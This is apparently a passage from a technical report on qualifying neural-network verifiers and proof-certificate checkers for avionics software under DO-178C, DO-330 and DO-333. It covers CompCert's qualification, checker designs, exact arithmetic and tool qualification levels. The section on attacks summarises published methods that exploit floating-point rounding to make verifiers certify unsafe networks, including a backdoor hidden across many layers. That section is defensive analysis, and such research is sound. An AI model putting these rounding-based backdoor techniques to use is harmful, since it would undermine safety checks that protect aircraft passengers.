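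MTU also kept testing the product. It ran the compiled software in a simulated environment and then on a real engine. The tests all passed, and together they covered every functional requirement of the system.

The main benefit was faster code. With the old compiler, MTU had switched off all optimisations to avoid the errors they might introduce. It was willing to use CompCert's optimisations because the proof covers them. Worst-case processor load fell by about 28% and stack memory use by about 40%. Kästner and colleagues also say that dividing up the qualification and restricting the code made the work much less complex, though they give no figure for the effort.

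### The ATR qualification

Airborne software has its own rules, so the nuclear case did not settle how authorities would apply them to CompCert. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announces the compiler's qualification for a computer for the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional airliners. According to AbsInt, this was the first time an applicant could claim certification credit for using a compiler on critical avionics software under DO-178C, DO-330 and DO-333.

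Applicants do not usually need to qualify a compiler, because they test the executable program on the aircraft's computer, which checks the compiler's output as well as the source code. An applicant who replaces some of these tests with proofs about the source code must also show that the proved properties still hold after compilation. DO-333 calls this property preservation.

AbsInt says this is the objective that CompCert supports, even with optimisations turned on. Formal verification of the source code can then replace some of the tests used to show that the executable meets its low-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. The credit is limited to those tests, so the applicant still has to verify the source code and meet all the other objectives.

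AbsInt does not state the TQL, the criterion or the software level. Under the rules, criterion 1 probably applies, because a compiler produces part of the airborne software. That would mean TQL-1 for level A software or TQL-2 for level B. AbsInt describes its qualification kit as suitable for the highest assurance levels, which is consistent with either.

The CompCert project's news page calls the qualification "a huge effort" that AbsInt developed with guidance from Airbus, but neither account gives the person-months, describes what Airbus contributed, or names the authority. EASA publishes the type-certificate data sheet for both aircraft, so it was presumably responsible, but there is no public statement of how its specialists weighed the proof. An applicant can cite the case as evidence that a proved tool was qualified, but the announcement doesn't show which documents, if any, the proof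 replaced.

The process was also slow. CompCert had its first public release in March 2008, and the Airbus evaluation appeared three years later. Obtaining credit on an aircraft took another 15 years, even though AbsInt supported CompCert commercially and an aircraft manufacturer wanted the result.

### What a proved certificate checker could expect

In both cases the proof seems to have given CompCert's users more credit or better performance, rather than an easier qualification. MTU could turn on optimisations, and the ATR applicant could drop some tests. For a neural network, a proof of the checker would similarly let an applicant rely on an accepted certificate without worrying that the checker had missed a flaw in it. The applicant would still have to state what the checker must do in the project, test it in the environment where it will run, and control its versions.

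That is a much smaller task than qualifying a compiler, because a checker needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4. The applicant would have to explain how Coq turns a proof into a program at TQL-4 but not at TQL-5. Leroy and colleagues expected this to be an issue for CompCert at the highest levels.

A correctness proof also has no formal advantage at TQL-5, because a checker with good test results and no proof can reach the same level. The benefit of a proof is technical, since it covers every certificate, while tests can show only that the checker rejects the faulty ones someone thought of.

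An applicant could divide the evidence as MTU did, using the proof for the checker's core and tests or comparisons for the code that reads the files and reports the result. Otherwise the checker would be open to errors in the same places as CompCert, whose known weaknesses are mostly at the boundaries of what its proof covers. In 2011 Airbus discussed an alternative, using a tool's proof without qualifying the tool. This would be more attractive to a university group with no qualification records, but neither the nuclear case nor the ATR case supports it, because both users qualified the compiler.

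## What must the checker itself satisfy?

A certificate checker must never accept a proof of a false property. The aviation rules require little evidence of this, so a checker could meet them and still contain a dangerous bug. An applicant who wants to trust the accepted certificates, as well as get certification credit for them, should therefore consider the checker's design before its paperwork.

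### Three designs

The design that takes the least work is a short conventional program that someone reads carefully, such as Marabou's original checker. Isac and colleagues proposed in 2022 to treat that checker's code as trusted because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. They proved on paper that a valid vector shows a leaf to be empty, but nobody has proved that the C++ code checks the vectors correctly. The trusted base therefore includes all of that code, the C++ compiler, and floating-point arithmetic with its rounding. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues that a checker needs a higher standard of reliability than this, ideally a proof of soundness, because every verdict depends on the checker.

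Desmartin and colleagues took a different approach with their Imandra checker, which they call Imarabou. Imandra is both a proof assistant and a programming language based on OCaml, so the team could prove statements about the same code that they run. They proved three things:

- If a leaf passes the checker's test, its linear constraints have no solution.
- The two branches of a ReLU split together cover every solution of the query.
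- All eight rules that Marabou uses to deduce bounds through a ReLU are valid.

An applicant would want a stronger theorem, that whenever the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, the query has no solution. Desmartin and colleagues leave that for future work and claim only a "certified core", so other papers overstate slightly when they call the checker formally verified. The code that connects the pieces is unproved. Suppose that code failed to remove the constraint z₁ ≤ 0 after checking the branch where the first unit is inactive. The active branch would then contain both z₁ ≤ 0 and z₁ ≥ 0, so the checker would examine only inputs with z₁ = 0. It might then find the branch empty when it isn't, even though all three proved statements would still be true.

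This mistake is unlikely in a functional program, which passes each branch its own copy of the bounds. The missing proof also looks manageable. It would start at the leaves and work upwards, using the second result at each split to show that a node has no solution if neither of its branches has one. Until someone completes that proof, the trusted base includes this connecting code, Imandra itself, the OCaml compiler, the library for exact arithmetic and the code that reads the certificate.

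The Imandra checker is slow. Desmartin and colleagues tested it on 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot without a map. Marabou solved the queries and wrote the proofs in about 0.92 seconds. Marabou's own C++ checker then took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average, while the Imandra checker took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every proof. The 90 Imandra checks took less than three hours in total, which is no obstacle in an aircraft project. But at the same ratio, a proof that takes the C++ checker ten minutes would take the Imandra checker about two weeks.

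The team attributes much of the difference to data structures it chose to make proofs easier. The 2023 version had a smaller gap, on different networks. Desmartin and colleagues converted that version to ordinary OCaml code and found it about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs, with every check finishing in under 40 minutes. They also tried storing only the non-zero entries of each vector, which ran faster than plain lists but was harder to verify.

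Researchers who build SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a true-or-false formula has a solution, have taken verified checking furthest. According to *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024), their annual competition has required certificates for "no solution" answers since 2013. In *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (2023), Tan, Heule and Myreen describe cake_lpr, a checker for such certificates. They proved that if cake_lpr reports that it has verified a result, the file named on its command line contains a formula with no solution. The theorem covers reading the file as well as checking the proof. It applies to the machine code that runs because they built cake_lpr with CakeML, a compiler that has its own correctness proof. The program can still run out of memory, but then it doesn't report success.

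The small remaining trusted base consists of the proof assistant, a mathematical model of the processor, and some assumptions about how the operating system handles files. Tan and colleagues report that these guarantees slow the checker only slightly, and their proof format lets several machines check parts of a large proof in parallel.

| | Marabou's C++ checker | Imandra checker | cake_lpr |
|---|---|---|---|
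| What it checks | Neural network proofs | Neural network proofs | SAT solver proofs |
| What its developers proved | The mathematics, on paper | The leaf test, the splits and the bound rules | The whole program, down to machine code |
| Main items in the trusted base | All the code, the compiler, rounding | Connecting code, file reader, Imandra, OCaml compiler | Proof assistant, processor model, operating system |
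| Numbers | Floating-point | Exact | None needed |
| Speed | About 0.05 seconds per robot proof | About 106 seconds per robot proof | Little slower than unverified checkers |

Nobody seems to have built a checker like cake_lpr for neural networks, but most of the necessary pieces exist. The SAT solver CaDiCaL produces the part of a PICID proof that shows the cases cover everything. The rest is arithmetic, and CakeML has been used for numerical certificates too. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes a checker for bounds on rounding errors, written in both proof assistants. CakeML compiled the HOL4 version into a verified executable in about 90 minutes. The Coq version was compiled with OCaml's ordinary compiler, which is not verified.

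### Why the arithmetic must be exact

In the small example network, the claim that y stays below 2 is false, because the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives exactly 2. The multipliers that proved y < 2.5 now leave 0 ≤ 0 in all three leaves, which is true and proves nothing. Suppose a faulty verifier lowers the multiplier for x₁ ≤ 1 by 0.0000001 in each leaf. In the leaf where both units are active, the weighted sum becomes

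−0.0000001x₁ ≤ −2 + 1.9999999 = −0.0000001.

This only requires x₁ ≥ 1, which x₁ = 1 satisfies. But numerical programs often treat very small numbers as zero, because rounding rarely leaves an exact zero. A checker that ignored coefficients smaller than a millionth would drop the x₁ term, be left with 0 ≤ −0.0000001, and report a contradiction. It would make the same mistake at the other two leaves, and so accept a complete certificate for a false claim.

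A checker with no tolerance can still accept a wrong proof if it rounds. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.8 gives about −0.0000000000000001 instead of 0. A checker that tests whether a maximum is below zero would accept this result as a contradiction. One error this small matters only when a property holds or fails by a tiny margin, but a sum over thousands of terms can accumulate many errors, and large coefficients can magnify them.

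With exact fractions, the coefficient −1/10,000,000 is not zero, so the checker rejects the leaf. No other multipliers could make it accept, because the point (1, 0) satisfies every constraint there. The checker must also read the numbers exactly. If it stored 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8 in binary floating-point before converting them to fractions, it would find 0.7 + 0.1 slightly smaller than 0.8, and exact arithmetic afterwards could not correct the error.

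An exact checker must also distinguish "y stays below 2", which is false, from "y never exceeds 2", which is true. The negation of the second claim is y > 2, so the original multipliers give 0 < 0, a contradiction. Desmartin and colleagues proved a version of Farkas' lemma that allows strict inequalities, and their checker uses this version to verify bounds. If a format supports only "at most" and "at least", the applicant can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stronger or weaker bound, whichever the requirement allows.

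The verifier can keep using rounded numbers. In Marabou's format the multipliers don't have to cancel the unknowns perfectly, because the checker replaces whatever remains with its worst-case value. For the true claim that y stays below 2.5, the correct vector for the leaf with both units active is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which gives a maximum of −0.5. If rounding turned the last entry into 0.999, 0.001h₂ would remain. Since h₂ is at most 2, this would raise the maximum by 0.002 to −0.498, which is still negative, so an exact checker would rightly accept the vector.

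Alethe, PICID's proof format, requires exact cancellation, so Isac and colleagues convert each of Marabou's vectors with an exact arithmetic library. This conversion adds the multipliers for the bounds that the original vector leaves out, but Marabou's other calculations are still subject to rounding.

Exact fractions can become very long as calculations grow. Even 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/11 comes to 131/231. In *Dandelion* (2022), a checker for approximations of functions such as sine, one multiplication could take up to six hours inside the proof assistant HOL4. *Dandelion* therefore moved the calculation to a verified executable, but the code that reads the executable's input has no proof.

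Farkas certificates should be much easier to check. *Dandelion* repeatedly reuses its results in further calculations, so the fractions keep growing, whereas a certificate checker multiplies each constraint once and adds up the products. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries and the length of the fractions. Floating-point weights and multipliers also have denominators that are powers of two, so a sum needs no denominator larger than the largest one in it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* suggests putting certificates into a standard, compact form before storing them. For example, a verifier could turn fractions into whole numbers, because multiplying every multiplier in a set by the same positive number doesn't affect the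 proof.

### The checker's criterion and level

The checker's tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the credit claimed, as the verifier's would. If the applicant claims only the proved property, criterion 3 applies and the checker needs TQL-5. If the proof also justifies dropping tests, criterion 2 applies and the checker needs TQL-4 for level A and B software.

Criterion 2 concerns dropping verification or development work on the airborne software, and qualifying a tool is neither kind of work. So the checker does not fall under criterion 2 merely because it spares the applicant from qualifying the verifier. Pothon's analysis of code generators supports this reading, since the program that checks the generated code needs only TQL-5 even when it spares the applicant from qualifying the generator at TQL-1.

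TQL-5 requires little. In FTP1055, the Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 14 objectives at this level, compared with 76 at TQL-1, and describes TQL-5 as "a full black box approach". The applicant doesn't need records of how the checker was designed, written or reviewed.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) explains that a TQL-5 tool needs no separate qualification plan, but that the project's certification plan must then contain the same basic information. This includes an overview of the tool and its interfaces, the qualification data that the applicant will produce, each organisation's responsibilities, and any special considerations, such as how the applicant ensures that the tool is deterministic. Exact arithmetic helps make a checker deterministic because an exact sum is the same whatever the order of the additions. A floating-point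 sum can change with that order, so a parallel checker that uses floating-point arithmetic might accept a borderline certificate on one run and reject it on the next.

### Sample requirements and tests

Most of the applicant's work at TQL-5 goes into the tool operational requirements, which cannot simply repeat the checker's user manual. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), someone must review the requirements to confirm that they cover the whole process that the tool replaces. For a certificate checker, that process is showing that no input allowed by the query violates the property. If the requirements omitted the comparison of the certificate with the query, for example, the checker could pass every test and still accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

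Pothon states his sample requirements as errors that the tool must detect, which suits a certificate checker well. The table applies this pattern to the small example. Each test starts from the valid certificate, in Marabou's format, for the claim that y stays below 2.5.

| Requirement | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The checker shall accept a complete, valid certificate. | Leave the file unchanged. | Accept |
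| The checker shall reject a certificate if any split lacks one of the two ReLU phases. | Delete the leaf where h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive. | Reject |
| The checker shall reject a certificate if the maximum at any leaf is not below zero. | Change the last entry of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) to 0.5, which raises the maximum to 0.5. | Reject |
| The same requirement, at the boundary. | Change the claim to "y stays below 2" in both files, which makes the maximum exactly 0. | Reject |
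| The checker shall reject a certificate if its copy of the problem differs from the query. | Use the query for a network with y = h₁ + 2h₂, whose output can reach 4. | Reject |
| The checker shall reject any bound that does not follow from an approved rule. | Change "z₂ ≤ 2, so h₂ ≤ 2" to "z₂ ≤ 2, so h₂ ≤ 1". | Reject |
| The checker shall reject a certificate with an unproven step. | Mark one leaf as unproven. | Reject |
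| The checker shall reject an incomplete file. | Cut the file off after the leaf where both units are active. | Reject |
| The checker shall not report acceptance if it stops early. | Run it with too little memory. | No acceptance |

In the test with the wrong network, the certificate is still a valid proof about the original network, so only the comparison with the query can detect the error. A test that also corrupted the arithmetic would not show whether the comparison works.

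Not every change to a multiplier makes a proof invalid. As the earlier calculation showed, a checker should accept 0.999 in place of 1. The person who writes the test therefore has to calculate the correct result for each change.

A checker for Alethe proofs must check each step and also confirm that the proof derives the empty clause, a statement that cannot be true. An Alethe proof is a list of steps, so if the last hundred are missing, the remaining steps may all still be valid even though the proof is incomplete. Truncation is less dangerous in JSON, because a program that reads it will normally notice that closing brackets are missing.

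A list of approved rules would also make Carcara easier to qualify, because the applicant could block every other rule, including the one that marks a step as unproven, and test only the rules on the list. General-purpose solvers use many Alethe rules that neural network proofs don't need. In the worked example that Isac and colleagues give for PICID, four rules are enough: one for adding inequalities, one for combining logical statements, and two for using an "if-then-else" statement. No rule for ReLU is needed, because PICID describes each ReLU unit in the query with an "if-then-else" statement and derives its bounds from that.

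Handwritten tests catch only the errors their author thought of, so an applicant should also generate tests automatically. A program could take thousands of valid certificates, change one number or delete one branch in each, and run the checker on the results. It is hard to know which of the checker's answers are right. Pothon suggests using a second, dissimilar tool to help test the first, and thinks the second tool needs no qualification if the first needs only TQL-5. The applicant could therefore run the altered certificates through two dissimilar checkers and investigate every disagreement.

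The people who wrote the checker may also write its tests. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) requires separate people for these tests only at TQL-1 and TQL-2. Separate authors are still worth having, because a developer who misunderstood a rule would probably repeat the mistake in its test.

### Does the proof assistant need qualification?

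If a checker's developers rely on a proof assistant, an authority could ask why it should trust the proof assistant. DO-330 addresses this in section 4.4.e, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) quotes and explains. The section covers tools used to build or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool, unless their output is verified. Such a tool needs the same TQL as the qualified tool if it could introduce an error into the qualified tool's output, and TQL-5 if it could only miss an error.

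Section 4.4.e does not apply to a checker at TQL-5. The applicant can mention the correctness proof as additional evidence without qualifying the proof assistant, the compiler or anything else used to produce the checker.

At TQL-4, whether the proof assistant needs qualification depends on how the developers use the proof. If they carry out all the reviews and tests that DO-330 requires and offer the proof as extra evidence, the proof assistant replaces none of that work and needs no qualification. If they use the proof to skip some of the work, the proof assistant could miss an error, so it would need TQL-5. That seems achievable for an established proof assistant, since TQL-5 has no requirements for how the tool was developed.

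The programs that turn the verified source code into an executable could still introduce an error. On a strict reading, they would need qualification at TQL-4 unless someone verified their output. Testing the finished checker should normally be enough, just as testing airborne software usually spares applicants from qualifying its compiler. With a checker like cake_lpr, the developers could also argue that the proof verifies the machine code, so only the proof assistant would need qualification. No one appears to have put that argument to an authority for a tool of this kind.

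For a checker of a few thousand lines, completing the full set of reviews and tests is probably easier than persuading an authority to accept a proof in their place.

### If the verifier could reach TQL-5, what does the checker save?

An applicant who claims credit only for the property could qualify the verifier itself at TQL-5. The verifier would have to meet the same 14 objectives as the checker, and again would need no records from its developers. The certificates would then seem to add work for no regulatory gain. They would also restrict the applicant to verifiers that can produce them, which handle much smaller networks than the fastest verifiers do.

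This objection is right about the paperwork. For one frozen version of a verifier at TQL-5, the checker saves little or nothing, and the applicant may spend more because some certificates will need repair or a longer run. The case for using a checker must therefore rest on other benefits.

The applicant must requalify a verifier for each new version that the project wants to use. This may take weeks, rather than the months that Alt-Ergo needed, if the applicant has automated the tests. With a qualified checker, a new version of the verifier requires only computing time for the extra checks.

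A checker can change too. Marabou's proof format had five rules for ReLU bounds in 2022, and the Imandra checker supports eight, some of which use an extra variable for the difference between a unit's output and its input. PICID's general logical rules protect better against such changes, since a verifier can express a new kind of deduction as a series of steps that the checker already supports.

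**Development records.** The difference is much larger at TQL-4, which calls for development records that a research group is unlikely to have. Producing them for α,β-CROWN would also mean dealing with PyTorch, CUDA and sometimes Gurobi. An applicant could write a certificate checker from scratch, with all the required records, and the project would still be small, so a checker may be the only practical option for this kind of credit.

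**Confidence from tests.** TQL-5 treats both the verifier and the checker as black boxes, but black-box tests reveal far more about a checker. If an applicant runs a verifier on 300 randomly chosen queries whose properties are false, and it never reports that one of them holds, the applicant can be 95% confident that its error rate on such queries is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 queries without an error. The queries would also have to resemble those in the project, and their counterexamples would have to be hard to find, because a verifier that finds a counterexample never reaches the code that might produce a false proof. Even the competition's SoundnessBench has only 60 queries.

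False certificates for testing a checker are much easier to make than difficult false properties for testing a verifier. The 2022 ACAS Xu experiment produced about 1.46 million leaves. An applicant could alter the vector in each one, calculate the correct result with an independent exact program, and have more than a million tests of the leaf check within a week. The applicant could test splits, bound rules and damaged files in the same way, and there are only a few kinds of each. No comparable list of cases exists for the verifier, because its behaviour depends on the order of its splits, the bounds it finds and the rounding at each step. A reviewer can also read all of a small checker, and its developers can prove it correct.

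## What does a valid certificate leave unproved about the deployed network?

An accepted certificate proves that a query has no solution, but the applicant needs to know how a program behaves in an aircraft. Between the two, someone writes the requirement as inequalities, a program translates the network file into equations, the verifier simplifies the result, and a compiler turns the network into code that rounds its calculations. A mistake in any of these steps can leave the applicant with a correct proof about the wrong network or property.

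### From the network file to the query

Suppose the first hidden unit of the small example network also adds a constant, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). At the input (1, 0), h₁ is now 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 3, so the claim that y stays below 2.5 is false. If the program that reads the network file ignores constants, it produces the same query as before. The earlier certificate still passes because the checker compares it with that query, and neither includes the constant.

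Such mistakes are easy to make because the file formats are loosely defined. Most verifiers read networks in ONNX, a common exchange format, and properties in a language called VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that neither has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its files mean. The ONNX documentation describes convolution in a single sentence and refers readers to software libraries for details of other operations. Engineers also convert trained networks to ONNX largely by hand, without verifying the result. An ONNX working group is defining a version of the format for safety-related systems, but the work was still at an early stage in January 2025.

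One remedy is for the checker to read the deployed weights, ideally from the executable file that goes into the aircraft, and build the equations itself. Exact arithmetic suits this because every weight stored in binary floating-point is an exact fraction. For example, a weight that an engineer writes as 0.7 becomes 11,744,051/16,777,216 in 32-bit form. Reading the weights this way removes the verifier's translator from the trusted base and catches an outdated set of weights. But the weights do not show how the code combines them, so the applicant still has to confirm that the layers in the query match those in the code.

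Comparing two independent translations, as the Kind 2 team did, would catch a mistake in one of them but not a misreading shared by both, which is a risk if both programmers relied on the same vague sentence in the ONNX documentation. An easier check is to run the deployed network on some inputs and test whether the results satisfy the query's equations to within rounding error. In the example, a single run at (1, 0) reveals the missing constant, because the network outputs 3 and the query allows only 2.

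### Simplification before the proof starts

In 2022, Isac and colleagues listed proofs for Marabou's preprocessing as future work. The gap appears to remain. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) says that proof production supports only some of the verifier's features, and the later work on proof minimisation reports no change to preprocessing. PICID, which uses Marabou as a component, has the same gap.

A correct checker can accept a proof of a false claim if the verifier miscalculates the bounds on hidden units. Desmartin and colleagues define a query as containing a lower and an upper bound for every unit, which the verifier calculates by passing the input range forward through the network. The checker takes these bounds as given. In the original example network, the claim that y stays below 1.5 is false, since y reaches 2. Suppose a preprocessing bug gives both h₁ and h₂ an upper bound of 0.7 instead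 of 2. Then y can be at most 1.4, which contradicts the negated claim y ≥ 1.5. The certificate needs no splits, and a correct checker accepts it.

This error is easy to prevent because a checker can recalculate the bounds in exact arithmetic with one pass through the network. For an ACAS Xu network, that takes about 13,000 multiplications per set of bounds. Other simplifications, such as merging or removing units, need separate proofs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* includes a certificate showing that a new inequality follows from existing ones, which could cover some of these steps.

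Proving the whole simplification has a precedent in MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many weighted logical conditions as possible. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) describes a preprocessor that writes out the simplified problem and a proof that its best solution has the same value as the original's. A formally verified program then checks the proof against both the original and simplified problem files. A neural network verifier could use the same arrangement, with a proof that the simplified query has a solution whenever the original does. Until one does, an applicant can switch preprocessing off where the verifier allows it, though some queries may then take too long to settle.

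### A property that misses the requirement

Even a perfect translation of the network is useless if the property is wrong. One source of error is the conversion of physical quantities into the numbers the network receives. Suppose the aircraft's software converts a distance d in feet to (d − 20,000)/60,000 before passing it to the network. A requirement about intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away then becomes an input range from about −0.308 to −0.303. If the requirement gives those distances in metres (457 to 549) and an engineer forgets to convert them to feet, the query covers intruders between 457 and 549 feet away. The verifier may well prove the property for that range, but the proof does not cover the intended one.

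Negation is another source of error, because a VNN-LIB file states the violation instead of the requirement. If the requirement is that score A stays below both B and C, a violation is any input for which A ≥ B *or* A ≥ C. An author who writes "and" asks only about inputs that break both conditions, and there may be none even if many inputs break one.

An input range can also be empty by mistake, for example if someone swaps the upper and lower limits. Every property holds for an empty set, so the verifier produces a valid certificate. The applicant can guard against this by finding an input that lies within the range.

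DO-333 requires the applicant to check each formal statement against its requirement, but Joyce quotes a note in the draft warning that this is difficult if the two are too far apart. For neural networks, the gap can be very large. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives a robustness property for an image classifier that can be written in one line of mathematics but takes about two thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

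Higher-level languages make the review easier. In Vehicle, for example, engineers can define the conversion from physical quantities to network inputs as part of the specification, and a compiler generates the low-level query. The compiler then becomes part of the trusted base. Vehicle can also pass a network property to a proof assistant, where engineers can use it to prove properties of the larger system. Vehicle's developers have not yet connected it to proof certificates from verifiers, but they expect this to be straightforward, according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026).

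Some requirements have no precise mathematical form. Nobody can write inequalities that describe every image a runway camera might produce, so specifications usually cover small regions around known images. A certificate for such a specification leaves the network's behavior on images outside those regions unproved.

### What DO-333 means by a conservative model

Joyce uses a power supply to illustrate DO-333's requirement that anything true of a formal model also be true of the real system. The supply responds to three inputs, x, y and z, and an engineer wants to leave y out of the model. In one simplified model, the power stays off after z until x arrives. This isn't true of the real system, so a proof based on the model could be wrong. A conservative model would have to allow for any effect y might have.

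A model can leave out detail if it still allows every behaviour of the real system. The triangle relaxation of ReLU meets this test because it contains every point on the ReLU graph. A query in real-number arithmetic fails it because it allows exactly one output for each input, and rounding in the deployed network may produce a slightly different one. A property can therefore be true of the query but false of the deployed code. Joyce found it unclear what evidence an authority would accept that a model is conservative, so an applicant should propose that evidence early.

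### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this difference in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained ordinary image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10), then verified them with MIPVerify, an academic verifier that relies on Gurobi. For each of 32 images per dataset, they reduced the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter the classification. They then took the changed image that came closest to altering the classification and adjusted its pixels at random, by at most 0.0000002 at a time, while staying within the permitted changes.

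Jia and Rinard ran this search against five ways of calculating a convolution in PyTorch, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the running network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The search succeeded in 32 of 64 cases for Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, but in only 8 of 64 for matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor.

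Jia and Rinard also built a network that CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, would wrongly verify. The network's decision depends on whether one unit's output exceeds 0.0000001. They set that unit's constant so that, without rounding, the unit would fall just short of activating for every permitted input. CROWN proved that the classification could not change, but they found inputs that changed it in all five implementations.

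In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside the verifier MIPVerify. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. One unit in their network adds a huge number, its negative and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the verifier's solver can lose the 1 and conclude that the unit never activates. They tried 8,500 combinations of weights with three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

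The huge weights would look suspicious, but Zombori and colleagues could hide them by spreading the multiplication over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, weights of around 2 are enough. They also used the trick to give an MNIST classifier a backdoor that changes the predicted digit whenever the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were vulnerable to small changes, the same as without the backdoor, when in fact all of them were vulnerable.

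A designer can exploit this effect to make a network misbehave only on the aircraft's computer. Suppose a unit adds the same three numbers, and the network gives correct answers when the result is 1 and wrong ones when it is 0. Without rounding, the result is always 1, so every sound verifier that ignores rounding proves the network safe. But if the aircraft's computer adds the 1 before cancelling the huge numbers, the result is 0 and the network gives wrong answers.

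A certificate checker with exact arithmetic would stop only some of these attacks:

| Attack | Does the property hold without rounding? | Would an exact checker stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard, trained classifiers | Unclear, and it may differ between cases | Only where the answer is no |
| Jia and Rinard, network built to deceive CROWN | Yes, by design | No |
| Zombori and colleagues, hidden backdoor | No | Yes, if the proof covers preprocessing |
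| Network that misbehaves under one order of addition | Yes | No |

Zombori and colleagues' backdoor is a real violation in exact arithmetic. An input that triggers it satisfies every constraint in a faithful query, so no valid certificate can exist for that query. However, MIPVerify calculates bounds before its main search and removes units that those bounds indicate are always inactive. If a verifier made the same rounding error during unrecorded preprocessing, the query would omit the backdoor and the checker would accept the proof.

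The success rates for Jia and Rinard's trained classifiers differed across five implementations that compute the same function apart from rounding. A clear violation of the property would probably have shown up in all five, so the differences suggest that rounding in the deployed network caused many of the failures.

An applicant that trains its own network has no reason to build in a backdoor, but one that buys a network might worry about one. The trained classifiers are more relevant because nobody had tampered with them. They failed on images chosen to lie at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, which suggests that properties with a wide margin are much safer. CROWN, which uses looser bounds, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones.

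Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. This left accuracy unchanged. When the backdoor survived the change, verification exposed it for 98.3% of the test images. The change disables the backdoor in about half of cases, so they suggest approving the altered network rather than the original. They expect other attacks could get around this defence.

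### Allowing for rounding in the proof

A more general remedy is to add an unknown error to each calculation in the query. In the original example network, the first equation becomes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + e₁, where e₁ can be any value between −0.0000003 and 0.0000003. The equations for z₂ and y get similar terms, e₂ and e₃. These limits are wide enough because rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes a result by at most about one part in 16.8 million, and no value in this network exceeds about 4.

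Marabou's certificate format can already express this, because each error is another variable with two bounds. For the leaf with both units active, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) now gives 2x₁ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ − y, which is at most 2 + 0.0000009 − 2.5 = −0.4999991. The certificate therefore still proves that y stays below 2.5, and it covers the network with or without rounding. The queries that Isac and colleagues describe have no such terms, so an applicant would have to add them, and each one gives the verifier another variable to handle.

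A simpler alternative is to prove a stricter property without otherwise changing the query. If the applicant proves that y stays below 2.4999, and shows separately that rounding changes y by less than 0.0001, the deployed output stays below 2.5. A useful limit on the rounding error is hard to find for a deep network, because each layer can magnify the errors of the one before. If every unit adds 50 inputs with weights of size 1, a worst-case estimate grows fiftyfold per layer. After six layers, an error of 0.0000001 becomes a limit of more than 1,500, although the actual error would be tiny. Trained networks often have smaller weights, but a crude estimate may still be too large to use.

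The applicant has to prove a limit on rounding error, not choose a margin by instinct. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness for 0.09999. The proof of the limit can have its own certificate, as *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* demonstrates for numerical programs.

Any such limit depends on how the network runs, so it must cover the number format, the order of additions and any shortcuts such as Winograd convolution. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state these requirements explicitly. They knew of no deep learning library that runs networks with exact arithmetic, so making only the verifier's arithmetic exact is not enough.

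Many embedded systems use quantised networks, which store weights and intermediate values as small integers, often of 8 bits. This avoids the problem of addition order, because integer additions give the same result in any order, provided the totals fit in the available memory. But quantisation changes the network far more than floating-point rounding does. If the weights must be multiples of 1/64, 0.7 becomes 45/64, or about 0.703. That error is more than 100,000 times as large as the error from storing 0.7 as a 32-bit floating-point number. A certificate for the original network is therefore poor evidence about the quantised network.

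The applicant should quantise first and build the query from the integer weights. The query must also represent the rounding between layers, which is a step function rather than linear. Error terms bounded by half a step can cover this too, but those bounds are much wider than for floating-point arithmetic and may make a true property impossible to prove. Verifiers designed for quantised networks model the integers directly, using different methods from Marabou and α,β-CROWN, so the applicant would need a different kind of certificate.

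### From the model to the code in the aircraft

The query describes a model of the network, even when it allows for rounding. DO-178C also has objectives for the executable object code, the machine instructions that run in the aircraft. Joyce describes a provision in DO-333 for analysing a formal model of that code directly. The other route is to prove the property on the source code or a model and then show that the later steps preserve it. A formally verified compiler such as CompCert can cover most of the step from C source code to machine instructions, but the applicant must still show that the C code performs the calculations in the query.

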